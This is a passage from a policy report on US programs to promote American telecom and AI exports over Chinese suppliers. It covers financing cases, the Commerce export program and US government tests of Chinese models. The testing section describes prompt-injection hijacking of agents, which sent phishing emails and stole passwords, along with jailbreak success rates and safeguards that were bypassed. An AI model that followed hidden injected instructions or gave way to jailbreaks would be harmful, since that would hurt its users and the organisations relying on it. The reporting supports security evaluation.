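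The group paid for its license anyway. Standard Chartered's Kenyan arm and other banks provided $400 million in short-term credit, according to Fana Broadcasting Corporate's *Safaricom gets $400m loan for Ethiopia license* (2022). The DFC had not paid out its loan when that article appeared in April 2022, and there appears to be no public report that it did so later.

### Whose equipment the network uses

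In March 2022 Matthew Harrison-Harvey, a Safaricom Ethiopia executive, named the network's suppliers in Capacity's *Safaricom picks Huawei and Nokia for Ethiopia network* (2022). Nokia would supply the core, the central systems that manage users and route their traffic, and would also cover Addis Ababa. Huawei would cover the rest of the country. He said that the company had gone through "a governance process" and that the Ethiopian government and the shareholders had approved the choice. One shareholder, CDC Group, held 10.9 percent and was owned by the British government, which had barred mobile operators in Britain from ordering more Huawei equipment for their 5G networks.

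Washington may have got part of what it wanted, because Huawei did not get the network's core, the part security officials usually worry about most. But no public evidence links the choice of Nokia to the loan, and Safaricom had said in March 2021, before it won the license, that it would use both Nokia and Huawei for 5G in Kenya.

Other lenders have since supported the network. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, invested $157.4 million in equity and lent $100 million. Its sister agency provided $1 billion in guarantees for the shareholders' investments (Norton Rose Fulbright, *London office advises Global Partnership for Ethiopia on IFC and MIGA investment*). In December 2025, Standard Bank provided another $138 million (Khoza, 2025, *Safaricom gets $138m boost Ethiopia's digital evolution*). IFC has also proposed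 lending up to another $350 million and investing up to $55 million in equity for the countrywide rollout.

The United States had offered a loan meant to keep Chinese equipment out. The World Bank Group, in which the United States is the largest shareholder, then financed an operator that had picked Huawei.

### What the loan could have changed

The highest bid won the license, so price is enough to explain the award. But the expected American loan may have encouraged the group to bid high. Long-term dollar credit is hard to get for a new business in Ethiopia, and Safaricom was soon looking for a way to replace its one-year bank loan. If the DFC had charged three percentage points less than a bank, a $500 million loan would have saved up to $15 million a year, or $150 million over ten years, a substantial sum next to the $250 million difference between the two bids. The group paid without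 the loan, however, which suggests that it could have entered Ethiopia without the American offer.

The offer had no visible effect on the choice of equipment. Safaricom already worked with Huawei in Kenya, so its engineers knew the equipment. Price and Huawei's ability to offer credit, as Chinese suppliers often do, may also have mattered, but Safaricom has not published the competing quotations. There are also no reports that American officials threatened Safaricom as they had threatened the cable's owners. Such a threat would have been harder to make, because an Ethiopian mobile network sells to Ethiopian subscribers, who would keep using it even if Washington objected to the equipment.

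Even if the DFC had paid out the loan, a strict ban on Chinese equipment might have been a bad bargain for Safaricom. The group planned to spend $8.5 billion over ten years, and on the assumptions above, the loan would have saved it less than 2 percent of that. If doing without Huawei had raised the cost of the whole plan by more than the loan saved, Safaricom would have done better to borrow elsewhere. Under the looser condition, it could have taken the loan and bought much the same equipment.

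### What two cases can show

| | SEA-ME-WE 6 | Ethiopian license |
|---|---|---|
| American money offered | $3.8 million in training grants; Export-Import Bank loans to support SubCom's bid | DFC loan of up to $500 million |
| Condition | Choose SubCom | No Chinese equipment in the network, or none bought with the loan (accounts differ) |
| Money paid | Grants reported as received | No public sign of payment |
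| Threat to the buyer | Sanctions that would drive away American customers | None reported |
| Final price gap | SubCom $125 million more expensive | Equipment prices not public |
| Supplier chosen | SubCom | Nokia for the core and capital, Huawei elsewhere |

Neither case shows the effect of a subsidy on its own, because in the cable contest the money came with a much stronger threat, and in Ethiopia it apparently never came. The two cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they cannot show how often American finance succeeds. They also differed in many other ways. The United States has a major cable builder but no company that makes a full range of mobile network equipment. Microsoft was one of the cable's buyers and favored SubCom, while Safaricom's group had no American member.

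The cases still show that a large American offer does not guarantee that a buyer will avoid Huawei, and that a Chinese supplier can lose even with the lowest price. To match HMN Tech's final price for a single cable by subsidy alone, the Program would have needed $125 million, more than it could spend in an average year.

In a third case, American officials first used diplomatic pressure to push HMN Tech out of a cable project linking Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia, two people involved told Reuters. Then, in December 2021, the United States, Australia and Japan announced that they would fund a cable on the same route. The funding gave the islands an alternative, but again there is no way to tell what it would have achieved without the pressure.

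### Research on American efforts against Huawei and ZTE

No published study appears to measure whether American finance changed what foreign operators bought from Huawei or ZTE. The closest evidence is a statistical comparison of the world's larger economies in 2021. Those that hosted many American troops or bought most of their arms from the United States were more likely to restrict Huawei's 5G equipment, while trade with the United States made no clear difference. This is a correlation, and it may arise because governments that already distrust China are also the ones that invite American troops. The finding fits the cable contest, in which the owners gave way because they depended on American customers.

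The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Washington had limited success against Huawei mainly because it could not offer a competitive American supplier of complete 5G networks. It noted that Huawei was involved in 5G even in some NATO countries, including Hungary and the Netherlands. On this view, part of the DFC's problem in Ethiopia was that it was lending money for non-American products. Nokia, a Finnish company, could supply them, but the DFC does not control Nokia's prices.

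In *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) use case studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia to argue that market forces alone cannot guarantee that other countries adopt American or allied technology. They want Congress to quadruple the DFC's lending authority to $240 billion. They also propose that embassies work out when a country's networks will need replacing, so that an American or allied offer is ready in time. The second idea is much cheaper and may address more of what went wrong. In the cable contest, SubCom needed the help of ambassadors in half a dozen countries and a threat of sanctions to overturn a decision the members had already made.

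The same paper recommends using American contributions to the World Bank and similar lenders to raise standards for technology purchases. The Ethiopian case supports this, because the network received IFC money but apparently none from the DFC. However, a borrower with other options might go to a commercial bank instead, as Safaricom did for its license.

To measure the effect of finance properly, researchers would need to know which suppliers each buyer was considering before the American offer, and at what prices. They could then compare buyers who received an offer with similar buyers who did not. The DFC and the Export-Import Bank presumably hold some of this information in their loan files. Telecom operators hold the rest and rarely publish losing bids.

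## The administration's AI export program and Pax Silica

The Trump administration began its own effort to sell American AI abroad ten months before Shaheen and Ricketts introduced their bill. On July 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Its stated purpose is worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program, and the department announced one on the 90th day, October 21, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

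Official documents now call the AI export program the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI. The term covers the same chips, cloud services and models as before.

Under the program, American companies form consortia that can together supply everything an AI service needs. The Commerce Department approves some of their offers and puts them on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. A new office in the department coordinates the work, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls that office the primary national gateway for these exports.

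### What a package must contain

Commerce published its rules for the menu in the Federal Register (2026). A "full-stack" package must cover five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure built for AI, such as chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labeling systems
- AI models and systems
- security for those models and systems
- applications for a sector or task, such as health care, farming or government administration

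A buyer may take only some of the layers, but the consortium must be able to supply all five. In each layer, the company that provides the largest share by value must be a member. One member, the "anchor", files the application and deals with the government. The anchor must have international experience, be headquartered in the United States, and not be a subsidiary of a foreign company.

The rules allow some foreign content in the "American stack." Commerce presumes the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, and a package that falls short can still win approval. The owner of a closed-weight model must normally be at least 51 percent American. For open-weight models, an American company can meet this test by handling deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. It could therefore build a package around a French open-weight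 model, but not around a Chinese company's. The Tech PATH Act is less clear about American products built on Chinese models, though Commerce's rule also leaves some doubt about how much retraining turns a Chinese model into a new one.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the model or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. For example, an Indian developer could provide the model in a package for India, while American companies supply the chips and the cloud. This would give a government that wants to build its own AI industry a reason to consider the American offer.

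Companies from China and the other countries of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. But applicants must disclose any hardware-layer product from such a company, which suggests that Commerce would not reject every package containing one. A data center with some Chinese parts might therefore qualify for the menu, though it would have more trouble meeting the Tech PATH Act's definition of trusted technology.

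### How Commerce chose the first packages

Consortia could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026. They had to name at least one target country or region and the foreign competition there, but they didn't need a buyer. The Federal Register notice favors packages for places where American help could sway a choice between American technology and an adversary's, but Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market.

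The department consults the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office. It considers whether a package follows the rules, serves the order's goals, protects national security and meets suitable cybersecurity standards. It does not score or rank applications and can approve any number of them, so one consortium's success does not reduce another's chances.

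The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications for the AI export program, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a department official, said in July that this was three times what the department had expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) also reported warnings from officials that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for their growing commercial work.

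The reviews took longer than planned. The Commerce Department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so even a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 19. The department named the first 33 consortia on November 16. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 companies leading them, some with several consortia. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks.

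Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, leads another consortium. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system, with data management from Informatica and AI agents that use models from Salesforce or other developers, as Stan (2026) describes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. A government that bought the package would mainly be subscribing to office software rather than buying chips.

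On November 30 Commerce opened a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. A ministry that wants a model and some training may find this more useful than the first route, though an American company still has to put together the application.

### What approval brings

Approved packages can receive help from several agencies, most of which the order asks to use powers they already have.

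| Source of help | What it can offer |
|---|---|
| Embassies and commercial officers | Introductions to foreign officials; support for an American bid |
| Commerce's export control staff | Priority in reviewing license applications |
| Export-Import Bank | Loans to foreign buyers; loan guarantees; export credit insurance |
| Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Loans; equity investments; guarantees; insurance against political risks |
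| Trade and Development Agency | Feasibility studies; technical assistance |

Under the Federal Register notice, an approved consortium gets priority when it applies for a loan but no guarantee of getting one, because the lender decides by its own rules. The government can also refuse the consortium an export license or support a competitor.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has promised "potentially billions in financing" through ExportSI, an initiative first called ExportAI. According to Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026), insurance and guarantees would support shorter deals, such as cloud systems or cybersecurity tools. Direct loans could pay for longer projects, such as data centers. Under a guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money and EXIM covers the loss if the buyer fails to pay. The bank can then charge less or lend for longer, but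 the buyer still has to repay the loan.

EXIM normally limits its support according to how much of an export is American. This can reduce support for AI hardware, because American chip designers have many of their chips made in Taiwan. The initiative counts some foreign content when setting the limit. In an example from EXIM, this raises the bank's support for a deal by more than $80 million, or about a third.

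The bank has plenty of unused lending authority. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts its legal ceiling at $135 billion and its current use at about $34.1 billion, which leaves roughly $100 billion. But the bank approved only $5.1 billion in medium- and long-term export credit across all industries in 2025 (EXIM, 2026). At that rate, it would need about 20 years to use the rest, even if no loans were repaid. The number of creditworthy projects and the staff to review them probably limit its AI lending more than the ceiling does, though 2026 was already a record year for the bank when it published the 2025 figure.

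EXIM needs Congress to renew its authority, which expires at the end of December 2026, before it can lend more. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* that legislators could extend the authority or let the bank close. When EXIM's authority lapsed in 2015, the bank could not approve new loans for five months. The DFC is safer because Congress renewed it in the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 and raised its limit from $60 billion to $205 billion.

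Credit and grants help different buyers. Suppose a health ministry borrows $10 million for computing equipment, and EXIM's support lowers the interest rate by two percentage points. The ministry saves about $200,000 in the first year and less each year after as it repays the loan. A $1 million grant under the Tech PATH Act would be worth more to the ministry, and would also help a government that cannot safely borrow. For a billion-dollar data center with paying customers, the loan matters far more, and the Program's annual budget would cover only a tenth of the cost.

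### Packages sold and financed so far

By early December 2026, three weeks after Commerce named the first consortia, there was no public sign that a foreign buyer had bought any of the 33 packages or that a federal lender had financed one. There is also no public figure for the packages' total value. The price of each package depends on how much of it a buyer takes.

An EXIM guarantee suggests what a financed sale could look like. It supported Cybastion, an American technology company, in building national digital infrastructure for an African government. EXIM called its financing "instrumental" in a contest with state-backed foreign suppliers. EXIM has an interest in describing its own financing this way, but the buyer and project are the kind that the Tech PATH Act is meant to reach.

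On November 23, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. This is the largest recent agreement, but it has no announced connection to the exports program. Up to 100,000 of the chips would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centers there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion, or 40 times the bill's $500 million.

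Qatar can pay for its own chips, but it needed Washington's permission to buy them. Granting that permission costs American taxpayers very little. Export licenses, which the Commerce Department controls, are probably the most valuable thing the United States can offer rich buyers of advanced chips. The Tech PATH Act's subsidies and training would matter more to poorer governments, whose orders are too small for a company like Microsoft to put much effort into winning.

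### Pax Silica

Pax Silica deals with the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models. The State Department announced it in December 2025 and held the first summit in Washington that month. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Most of these countries have something the supply chain needs. Japan and South Korea make chips or the materials for them, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital.

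The declaration is a statement of intent that commits its signatories to fairly little. They say they will work together on secure supply chains, look for joint investments, and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern. They do not promise to buy American AI or remove Chinese equipment, so the United Arab Emirates could sign even though its mobile operators use Huawei.

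The initiative has since moved closer to trade promotion. In June 2026 the State Department announced new projects at the US Institute of Peace, and the under secretary for economic affairs promoted a shared international commitment on the future of AI (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade in materials helps companies that build AI hardware, but it would affect a health ministry choosing a cloud provider only indirectly, through prices and delivery times.

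Pax Silica members remain subject to American chip controls. In November 2026 Commerce began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the first signatories, and to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new license if they meet certain reporting requirements. This exemption may help American exports, but it lets an American cloud company bring chips to its data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can, even though Singapore is a founding partner.

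The bill would let the Program support Pax Silica, and the two overlap most in data centers and networks. Coordination within the State Department should be manageable, because the under secretary who promotes Pax Silica appears to be the official the cyberspace bureau now reports to. Coordination with the Commerce Department would be harder.

### Sellers' packages and buyers' requests

The bill starts with a foreign government's request, whereas the Commerce Department's export program starts with what American companies want to sell. MeriTalk says the bill would add a more formal framework for procurement and financing to the Commerce program.

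| | Commerce's exports program | Tech PATH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An American consortium's package or, on demand, a particular deal | A foreign government's request |
| Lead department | Commerce, consulting State | State, coordinating with Commerce |
| Buyers | Governments and companies | Governments and international organizations |
| Products | AI; menu packages must cover five layers | AI, telecom, cybersecurity, other software and hardware |
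| Money | Referrals to existing lenders | Up to $500 million, if Congress appropriates it |
| Human rights vetting | Not among the listed selection criteria | Required |

A menu is faster because the companies have already agreed on who supplies what and Commerce has already reviewed them, but a request is more likely to lead to something the ministry can use. A health ministry might need only a small model, a modest cloud contract and six months of training, and a consortium has little reason to tell it so. The bill also covers edge AI, including phones, while the menu was designed around chips, servers and clouds.

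The bill and the export program could work together. The State Department could help a ministry abroad describe its needs, pay for a study and train the staff, and an approved or on-demand consortium could then compete for the contract. EXIM could lend money for the equipment. This would work only if someone made sure the study came before the sales visit.

Without such an arrangement, the Commerce and State Departments would duplicate much of each other's work. Commercial officers and State's technology officers would visit the same ministries, perhaps with different offers. Both departments would study the same suppliers' ownership and the same country's export controls, although officials already complain of staff shortages. TECHGATE, which has its own contractor, could also approach the same ministries.

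The two programs would also conflict. The State Department might subsidize a supplier that Commerce had turned down, or refuse one on the menu because of a Chinese part or investor. If it avoided this by subsidizing only packages from the menu, the ministry would have fewer choices, and small American companies outside the consortia would lose the help the bill promises them. Human rights vetting could cause a sharper disagreement if the State Department found a government ineligible for the Program while American commercial officers were offering it AI for its police.

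The executive order lets Commerce choose the packages, but it puts the secretary of state in charge of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates federal financing for AI exports. The bill would also give the State Department the Program's money. Commerce would still choose the packages and control export licenses, and neither department could overrule decisions that belong to the other. A serious dispute over a particular sale would therefore probably go to the White House.

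### A bill for open-source models

Neither program is well suited to competing with open-source models, which anyone can download for free. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September that Congress was advancing another bill, which would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones. Like the Tech PATH Act, that bill will expire when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

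Such a bill could complement the Tech PATH Act. A ministry that wants to keep its records on its own machines needs an open-weight model, and the State Department can help it install an American one only if a good one exists. Publicizing the risks of Chinese models would cost little, but it would persuade foreign officials only if the evidence were sound and the American alternatives had been tested in the same way.

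### The dispute over promoting AI exports

Supporters believe wide adoption will keep America in the lead. The executive order also connects adoption with stronger alliances, and the Federal Register notice adds the aim of reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Fogel called the contest a "race America has to win". Supporters argue that countries that build on American chips and clouds will keep buying them, and that the income will pay for the next generation of products. Like the comparison with arms sales, this argument is more convincing for clouds and data centers than for models.

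Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the program will approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft and use government help where it changes a country's choice. Commerce's rules partly address this concern by giving preference to contested markets. Approval also brings no automatic subsidy, and borrowers have to repay EXIM. But the rules don't require a consortium to show that a sale would fail without help, and a company as large as Microsoft already has sales offices worldwide.

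Big packages can also fail when there is too little demand for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. At full power, it would have used electricity equal to more than a third of Kenya's peak demand. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends checking whether there is lasting demand for a project of the proposed size, and offering smaller projects where they fit better. This is an argument for starting with the buyer, as the bill does.

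The same think tank recommends giving priority, where necessary, to packages that address partners' worries about sovereignty and data privacy, for instance by keeping the infrastructure in the country. These worries are reasonable, because a government that moves from Huawei to an American cloud still depends on a foreign supplier, and Washington can change the terms later. The November chip rule, for example, lists import restrictions and a lower export control status among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. American officials can reply that these measures are for evaders, and that National Champion Enterprises let partners keep part of the stack at home. But that option is available only in exceptional cases and mainly helps countries that already have a capable AI company.

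Other critics fear that exported chips will end up serving China. In May 2026 Commerce closed a loophole that may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries receive the most advanced American chips for almost a year. Nobody knows how many they received, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The November rule went further and restricted chips for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Qatar agreement also requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities. Whether such controls work will depend on how well the department monitors 300,000 chips overseas.

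Direct sales to China may matter more than leaks. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The total is almost three times the maximum for Qatar, although the chips may differ in power. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived. If most arrived, the United States would be supplying Tencent and Alibaba, two of the Chinese cloud companies that its export program is trying to beat.

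## US government tests of Chinese models and the security argument

Shaheen and Ricketts want to subsidize foreign buyers partly because they think Chinese technology puts those buyers at risk. According to the bill, Beijing may compel Chinese suppliers to give it access to a customer's data, networks or systems. For AI, this claim combines three risks, and a buyer can face any of them without the others, depending on how it uses the technology. A Chinese company may pass on text that customers send to its servers. A Chinese model may have faults or political bias even when a ministry runs it on its own machines. A ministry may also come to depend on a Chinese supplier for chips, updates and repairs that could stop coming.

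The US government's published tests mostly concern faults and bias. They are run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI recently put "Super Intelligence" in its name after a presidential order. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA rushing to comply with the same order.

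### The 2025 study of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

For a ministry, the most important finding is that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Agents are models that can act on a user's behalf, for example by reading and sending email, and an attacker can hide instructions in a message they read. A health ministry whose assistant opened mail from outside would have good reason to worry about this. In a simulated office, hijacked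 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents built on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts, while those built on the leading US model never did.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. This weakness matters more for a public chatbot than for an internal tool, because a ministry's own doctors have little reason to jailbreak a tool they use for work.

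On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. The underlying rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that V3.1 echoed party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models. The questions were about subjects on which Beijing has a position, so the rates have little bearing on summaries of patient records and more on a school textbook or a briefing on Taiwan.

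The best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that one US model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini. But a ministry that wants to keep its records on its own servers can't use GPT-5-mini, because the model can't be downloaded. It has to compare the cost of running DeepSeek with that of another open-weight model, such as gpt-oss.

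### Newer Chinese models did better on hijacking

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. The differences between languages suggest that a Latin American ministry would see less of the bias than a Chinese-speaking user would. Testing would be needed to tell whether the same holds for Swahili or Malay.

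The following spring, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the best US models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. The gap may be smaller for some models, such as GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

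The report on GLM-5.2 is the most useful of these evaluations for a buyer, because it covers ability, hijacking and refusals. Its ability scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
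| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: advanced high school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matched the American models in science and mathematics but was far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably a better guide to how well a model will handle new tasks. None of the benchmarks tests a task like summarizing a patient's history.

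GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. CAISI tried to make it carry out four harmful tasks through emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks in each case, but never succeeded. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The 12-to-1 ratio from 2025 is therefore an outdated guide to at least one Chinese supplier.

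GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

CAISI's next two evaluations focused on hacking. Its test of Kimi K3, run jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

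CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model, published on September 17, 2026, found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

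AI models' hacking ability is a serious public danger, but it is a weak reason for a health ministry to buy an American one. A criminal can download GLM-5.3 and attack the ministry whichever model its doctors use. A model that is better at hacking could also help the ministry find flaws in its own software. The case for subsidizing an American supplier has to rest on risks the ministry would avoid by choosing that supplier.

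### The evaluator's interest and the copy it tested

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the American AI export program. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek study showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's mandate includes helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A foreign official could reasonably ask whether the center would publish results that favored a Chinese product.

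CAISI has published some, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also describes its methods in detail and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' scores. But outsiders cannot repeat its private tests, and it chooses which models and risks to examine. The GLM-5.2 report has no results on political censorship or cost, two of the main subjects in 2025.

Tests from outside the US government add to the evidence. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The security company Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This would matter to a buyer even if no attacker were involved.

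CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's paid services. It warned in its report that those services might give different results, especially on security. A provider can add filters that block attacks, or censorship that the downloaded model lacks. The security tests also compared GLM-5.2 without added filters to American models protected by their developers' filters. That comparison is fair for a ministry choosing between a download and an American subscription, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

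### Text sent to a Chinese provider

The bill's claim is strongest for websites, apps and paid services that run on Chinese servers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies need internal approval, but neither law gives companies a way to contest a demand in an independent court. DeepSeek has told users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China, where these laws apply.

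There is less public evidence that Beijing has used these powers on foreign customers of AI companies. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without their consent. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve its service and had stopped. The regulator did not report that the Chinese government had obtained the prompts. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence.

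In the best-known allegation involving a foreign government, Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China built the headquarters, and Huawei helped equip it. A Chinese ambassador called the report absurd, and the African Union's leadership also denied it.

China also rejects the broader charge. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, its foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. The statement did not address what Chinese law permits. Huawei's lawyers have argued that the law does not authorize orders to put backdoors in telecom equipment, and the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that it would refuse such an order. Outsiders have no good way to check how a company would respond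 to a secret order.

Buying from an American provider would remove this exposure to Chinese law, as long as the provider didn't pass the data to a Chinese company. It would also make the data subject to US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can make a provider hand over data it controls, including data stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. A court reviews the program's rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets.

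In June 2025 French senators asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. Amazon's cloud business has reported that since 2020 it has not disclosed any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States in response to a US government demand. The Justice Department argues that the CLOUD Act clarified an existing power and that many other countries claim a similar one.

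American law offers more protection than Chinese law, because companies can challenge many orders in independent courts and publish some figures on the demands they receive. But foreign governments have had reasons for concern. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had collected data from American internet companies. The next year Germany's interior ministry decided to end a network contract with Verizon, partly because it feared American surveillance. Another leaked document described American agents intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing surveillance tools. John Chambers, then the head of Cisco, complained to President Obama that this would damage trust in American products.

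A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own secure server need not send patients' records to China or the United States, which protects them from both governments' powers over AI providers. A downloaded Chinese model can therefore expose less data to a foreign government than an American model used over the internet. If the ministry instead rented a Chinese model from an American cloud company, US law would apply. The bill's definition of trusted technology depends on who controls or influences the supplier and doesn't consider where the model runs.

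### Faults and bias inside a local model

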